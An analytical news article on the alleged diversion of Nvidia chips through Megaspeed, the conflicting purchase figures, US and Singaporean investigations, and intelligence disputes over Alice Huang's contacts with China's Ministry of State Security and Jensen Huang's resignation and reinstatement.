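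Bloomberg found from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells. Nvidia has cataloged about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI lists Megaspeed at 111,000 H100-equivalents in its list of alleged smuggling. That is 2.2 for each missing chip, which is about right if most of them are Blackwells.

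Nvidia's count of 86,000 chips is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report, which Crypto News Navigator repeats, that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited the sites. If more than 68,000 of the imports were Blackwells, the staff could have seen at most about 72,000 chips of all kinds on those visits. The count must therefore include chips that Nvidia counted later or in some other way.

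Missing chips could be in a warehouse, in transit or in a building that Nvidia has not visited. But 50,000 Blackwells in use would need roughly 100 megawatts, so Megaspeed could answer much of the suspicion by identifying a data center outside China that uses that much power. If the chips are still in boxes, it could let someone open them. But Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, as Jensen Huang acknowledged in a Senate hearing on 3 December (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

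Other signs point the same way. A Commerce Department official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia in late 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still packed in boxes, according to Swan, Haberman and colleagues in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, the Times story that made the affair public. In an October 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Cotton's office cited reporting that the offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty and that most executives were based in China. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, relaying press reports, said that some of Megaspeed's chips had turned up in a data center project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip in Shanghai with a serial number from a Megaspeed order would be far better evidence than a gap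 between two counts.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. That is hard to reconcile with *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026), a news agency report that describes Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen, as Megaspeed's former controlling shareholder. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade through public records, found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

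### Why the purchase totals differ

Published figures for what Megaspeed bought range from $2 billion to $4.8 billion.

| Amount | What it covers | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Megaspeed's planned purchases | A year from mid-2024 | Press reporting |
| $4.6 billion | Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia | 2023 to November 2025 | Customs data |
| $4.8 billion | Purchases by its Malaysian sister company | June 2024 to February 2026 | Trade records |

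The lowest figure comes from a Times investigation in October 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Alice Huang committed to spending that much over the following year, then attended a party with Jensen Huang at a Taiwan trade show in 2024. The other two figures describe largely the same goods over different periods, so adding them would count many chips twice. The $4.8 billion includes equipment that merely contains Nvidia technology. It covers only one company in the group, so the group's total could be higher.

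Accounts also conflict on when Megaspeed stopped buying. Shilov says in Tom's Hardware that it stopped in mid-2025 and abandoned plans for another $3.2 billion of systems. Swan and colleagues found that Megaspeed and its affiliates kept buying Nvidia products in 2026, often through intermediaries. Both accounts may be right if Megaspeed only stopped ordering in its own name. Much of its equipment came from the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, rather than directly from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through such intermediaries, which makes them hard to trace once they are built into servers.

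### Two investigations and a denial

American authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). That same month American officials and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed together and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's police later confirmed an investigation into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", as CryptoRank's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations* reports. Huang left Megaspeed at the end of August 2025.

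The Justice Department now leads the American criminal case. Its National Security Division is looking at the company and Alice Huang, according to an Associated Press story that The Korea Times ran as *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's extramarital affair could cause collateral damage*. Megaspeed says its business was lawful. In a statement in the Times's October story, the company said outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation and that it would cooperate with the US government.

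On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, so their suppliers need a license, which the department expects to refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule's reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. The department's regulations let it list a company that has taken part in harmful activity or one that poses a significant risk of doing so. It chose the second, weaker ground and did not state that Megaspeed had diverted any chips. The department may have worded the rule cautiously to protect the criminal case, or it may lack proof.

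Nvidia's account has changed a good deal. As late as October 2026, when Megaspeed had been on the no-sell list for 16 months, Nvidia's spokesman said the company had investigated the smuggling claims and debunked them, and Jensen Huang called his dealings with Megaspeed normal. In the Senate, Huang said publicly for the first time that smugglers had got Nvidia's chips into China and that he had known of the federal investigation since 2024, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

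Nvidia's chief executive still did not blame Megaspeed. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) reports that he said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted the chips, while the Associated Press reports a narrower statement, that Nvidia had found no proof and was still investigating. Nvidia has been refused access to some of the chips, so its failure to find proof is weak evidence that none were diverted.

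### An American in the intercepts

Swan and colleagues could not determine which agency was monitoring Alice Huang or why it had started. The monitoring reportedly took place under Section 702. She was easy to target under that law because she was a foreigner who ran a company in Singapore and dealt with American suppliers. An analyst would not have needed evidence that she was a spy to target her, so the surveillance is weak evidence against her.

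Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they do collect an American's side of a conversation with a foreign target. Their reports normally replace the American's name with a phrase such as "a US person". An official who needs the name to understand the report can ask for it, which is called unmasking. unwire.hk's *《華郵》揭魯比奧強硬備忘錄 借 CIA 情報促黃仁勳辭職 華府內部晶片政策角力激烈* (2026) summarizes CNN's account, in which officials unmasked an American who had been in contact with a Megaspeed executive and learned that it was Jensen Huang. RedState's *Ratcliffe's Revelations About Alice Huang Raise the Stakes for Lutnick's Senate Testimony* (2026) describes a request for a court order, but the agency that wrote the report usually decides whether to unmask a name.

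The surveillance was still running in late October 2026, more than four months after Congress let Section 702 expire. If the agencies were relying on that law, her case fits the intelligence director's testimony that the lapse had hardly affected collection.

Alice Huang was in contact with an MSS officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, and American officials believe that her business partner, Kang Wei, also had links to the ministry, according to *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a later Times story carried by The Straits Times. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Chip Scandal* adds that she appears to have met officials of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, and that the intelligence includes shipping records connecting her and Kang to a network of Southeast Asian companies. American agencies thus had both intercepted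 messages and trade documents about one supplier of computing power.

### The Rubio memo

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, wrote a classified memo dated 30 March 2026 about Alice Huang's alleged links to Chinese intelligence. A few senior officials saw it shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *US memo mentioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's ‘romantic ties’*, which cites the Financial Times.

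People briefed on the intelligence told the Times that the MSS had recruited her to collect information on Jensen Huang. It wanted to learn more about American AI chips and perhaps get Nvidia to push for the sale of its most advanced chips to China, according to The Business Times' *China recruited exec at Singapore data centre firm to spy on Nvidia*. The press reported the memo's existence in early November, and within days Huang admitted to an affair with her. He resigned on 12 November. Besides the spy allegation, the causes included a relationship with a subordinate that the Times had also reported, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*.

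The Washington Post then reported that Rubio had taken a CIA report and restated it in firmer language. *Bericht* (2026), a German news agency report, says he revised the CIA's report itself. unwire.hk more carefully explains that the Post described a separate document and that the original was unchanged. A national security adviser is entitled to draw a stronger conclusion than the analysts did, but officials who read only his version might have mistaken his conclusion for the analysts'.

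### One set of facts, several readings

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the FBI, the CIA and Rubio agreed on the facts but not on what they meant, according to Business Standard's *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*. CNN found similar disagreement two weeks earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Is The Spy Narrative Falling Apart?*

| Who | Reported view of Alice Huang | How it became public |
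|---|---|---|
| Rubio's memo | The MSS recruited her, potentially as an asset | Leak |
| CIA | No clear sign that she had sensitive national security information or passed it on, but new evidence may emerge | Unnamed sources |
| FBI | The intelligence does not show that she is an officer or an asset | Unnamed sources |
| Some officials at ODNI | "Chinese spy" is inaccurate and too strong | Unnamed sources |
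| Todd Blanche, attorney general | "No conclusions" about who she is | On the record |
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Unclear whether she was an asset | On the record |

Part of the disagreement is over the words "officer" and "asset". An officer works for the service, as Xu Yanjun did for the MSS. An asset is an outsider whom the service uses as a source or helper. Analysts could disagree about whether a businesswoman who answers an officer's calls because refusing seems dangerous is an asset. The CIA attributes the contact to Chinese law, which requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence officers. The law alone is not evidence against her, but more than a year of contact with an MSS officer is some evidence.

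Such contact is still not very surprising for someone in her position. The MSS wants to help Chinese companies get around the chip controls, so its officers would naturally take an interest in one of the largest buyers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They might have wanted news of deliveries and inspections without having any plan involving Nvidia's chief executive. Reuters was told that the CIA's reporting dealt mainly with her role at Megaspeed and its diversion of chips, which many officials consider a greater threat than the affair.

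The dates also count against the idea that the MSS sent her to Jensen Huang. Huang testified that he met her in 2023 and that their affair ran from the second half of 2024 to early 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO faces ridicule and rebuke from both parties over affair scandal* (2026). Her reported contact with the MSS officer began in spring 2025. The ministry may instead have recruited her because of him. But the agencies may only have begun listening that spring and missed earlier contact.

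Her contact with the officer also continued for a year after she left Megaspeed, and for months after the affair ended. An officer interested only in Megaspeed's orders had less reason to keep talking to her by then, unless she was still involved in the wider network. One interested in Nvidia might have stayed in touch, hoping she would regain access to the company.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that she had sought a job handling Nvidia's relations with the Chinese government and that he had advised against hiring her, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang admit about his affair in congressional testimony?*, which draws on the BBC. If she was an agent, that job would have given the MSS an excellent source on what Nvidia planned to sell in China. It would also have suited an unemployed executive with contacts in Beijing, so the application doesn't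 do much to show whether she was an agent.

### Whether she passed anything on

The most worrying item in the press reports is CNN's description of an intercept suggesting that someone close to Jensen Huang or Nvidia was a source of information that ended up in Chinese intelligence reporting. If the description is accurate, American agencies can see some of what Chinese intelligence officers receive, and that material included information about Nvidia. But the description doesn't identify the source, and many people are close to a company with tens of thousands of employees.

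In a closed-door interview with House committees on 1 December, Jensen Huang said that his devices had been left "unmonitored" in Alice Huang's presence at least once. Lawmakers said the devices, a computer and a smartphone, held sensitive non-public business information. Two days later, in the public Senate hearing, he denied leaving devices in her possession, according to Republic World's *Alice Huang Affair Ended by Early 2026, Trump Called Twice After Departure*. He could have meant that he never handed them to her, but that difference would matter little to an MSS officer. If the phone was locked, most people still could not have read its contents. He also told the senators that he had never given her confidential information and did not think she was a spy.

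Nvidia's board said in early November that it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. It had only just begun its investigation, so the statement reflected only what it knew at the time. When the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, it cited an assurance from unnamed senior government officials that he posed no security risk, according to Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*.

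Beijing might have valued Jensen Huang's conversations with Trump more than Nvidia's files. The president often telephoned Huang about AI and the economy, and no satellite or company filing could show what Trump intended to allow. A businesswoman who heard a summary over dinner could pass it on without touching a device or leaving a trace in Nvidia's logs. Beijing hardly needed an agent to influence Nvidia, though. A former Commerce Department official pointed out to CNN that Huang already argued in public for selling more chips to China.

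Everyone who has characterized the intelligence had an interest in the outcome. Some national security officials resented Jensen Huang's influence over Trump and wanted to reduce it, two former officials told the Post. Trump and Vice President JD Vance wanted him back at Nvidia, and Trump said that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The FBI's assessment reached the press only after Trump had declared that Jensen Huang was no threat. The Chinese embassy called the reports "unsubstantiated" and "nothing but smears" but didn't address any detail. Alice Huang hasn't answered reporters' questions.

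On the public evidence, she was probably in regular contact with the Ministry of State Security, since officials who otherwise disagree accept the underlying facts. It is reasonable to suspect that she told the ministry about Megaspeed's business. The claim that the ministry directed her to spy on Jensen Huang is much weaker, because it comes from a memo that outsiders have not read, and the agencies whose reports it was based on have not endorsed it.

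### Two years without action

American officials saw the boxes in Malaysia in late 2024 and blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, less than a month after the Times published its story. Officials told Swan and colleagues that some investigations and proposed sanctions involving China or Nvidia had stalled inside the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December and will probably be asked about the delay. Investigators took 29 months to bring charges in the Supermicro case, but there they had to find the evidence first, whereas officials suspected Megaspeed early on.

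Trump heard about the intelligence roughly a year before the public did and chose not to act on it, according to Swan and colleagues. In May 2026 Rubio raised it with him again aboard Air Force One on the way to Beijing, before Jensen Huang joined the delegation in Alaska. Trump has said that nobody in his government told him the woman was a Chinese asset, but also that the concerns "could have been mentioned". Both statements could be true if his advisers described her contacts without calling her an asset.

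Nobody gave Jensen Huang a defensive briefing, the warning that American agencies sometimes give to people whom foreign spies are targeting. He told Senator Jack Reed that he had received no security briefing from the government, according to Voice of America's *Керівник Nvidia відповів на питання сенаторів США про свій роман*, and he says he learned of Alice Huang's suspected links from the news. The agencies may have kept quiet because a warning could have reached her and ended the surveillance, but their reason is unclear. Without a warning, he continued the affair after he knew that Nvidia had blacklisted her company, and his lawyers told him that he need not mention the affair on his security clearance form.

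The agencies also shared little with one another or with Congress. The National Security Council held no cabinet-level meeting on Megaspeed before he resigned, so nobody made the FBI, the CIA and Rubio argue out their differences. Reuters reported on 26 November that the agencies had not shared the intelligence reports with Congress. On 5 December CIA director John Ratcliffe said he had briefed the Gang of Eight, the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence. He may have briefed them after the story broke, or orally without handing over the reports. He also said several agencies had contributed and had informed policymakers in good time. He was probably right about the timing, since Trump and Rubio had the information long before anyone acted on it.

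The leaks then gave the warning that a defensive briefing might have given. The MSS now knows that American agencies were monitoring her communications and had identified her contact, so it can work out which channels the two used and stop using them. The Times dates the end of the contact to autumn 2026, about when its first story appeared, but doesn't say that the story caused it.

### What a court could hear

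An export control case against Megaspeed could rely on invoices, customs entries, delivery records and the testimony of warehouse staff in Malaysia. Prosecutors could present all of this to a jury without revealing a source, as they hope to do in the Supermicro case. Rubio said on 2 December that the administration would find out whether and how restricted chips had reached unauthorized buyers, and that Nvidia had agreed to cooperate.

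An espionage case would be much harder. Prosecutors would have to prove what Alice Huang passed on and what she intended, and the intelligence may not contain evidence of either. If they used messages collected under Section 702, they would have to tell her so, and her lawyers could challenge the surveillance. The agencies might rather drop a charge than defend the surveillance in court. Huang would also have to be in the country, and neither Reuters nor the Associated Press has been able to find her.
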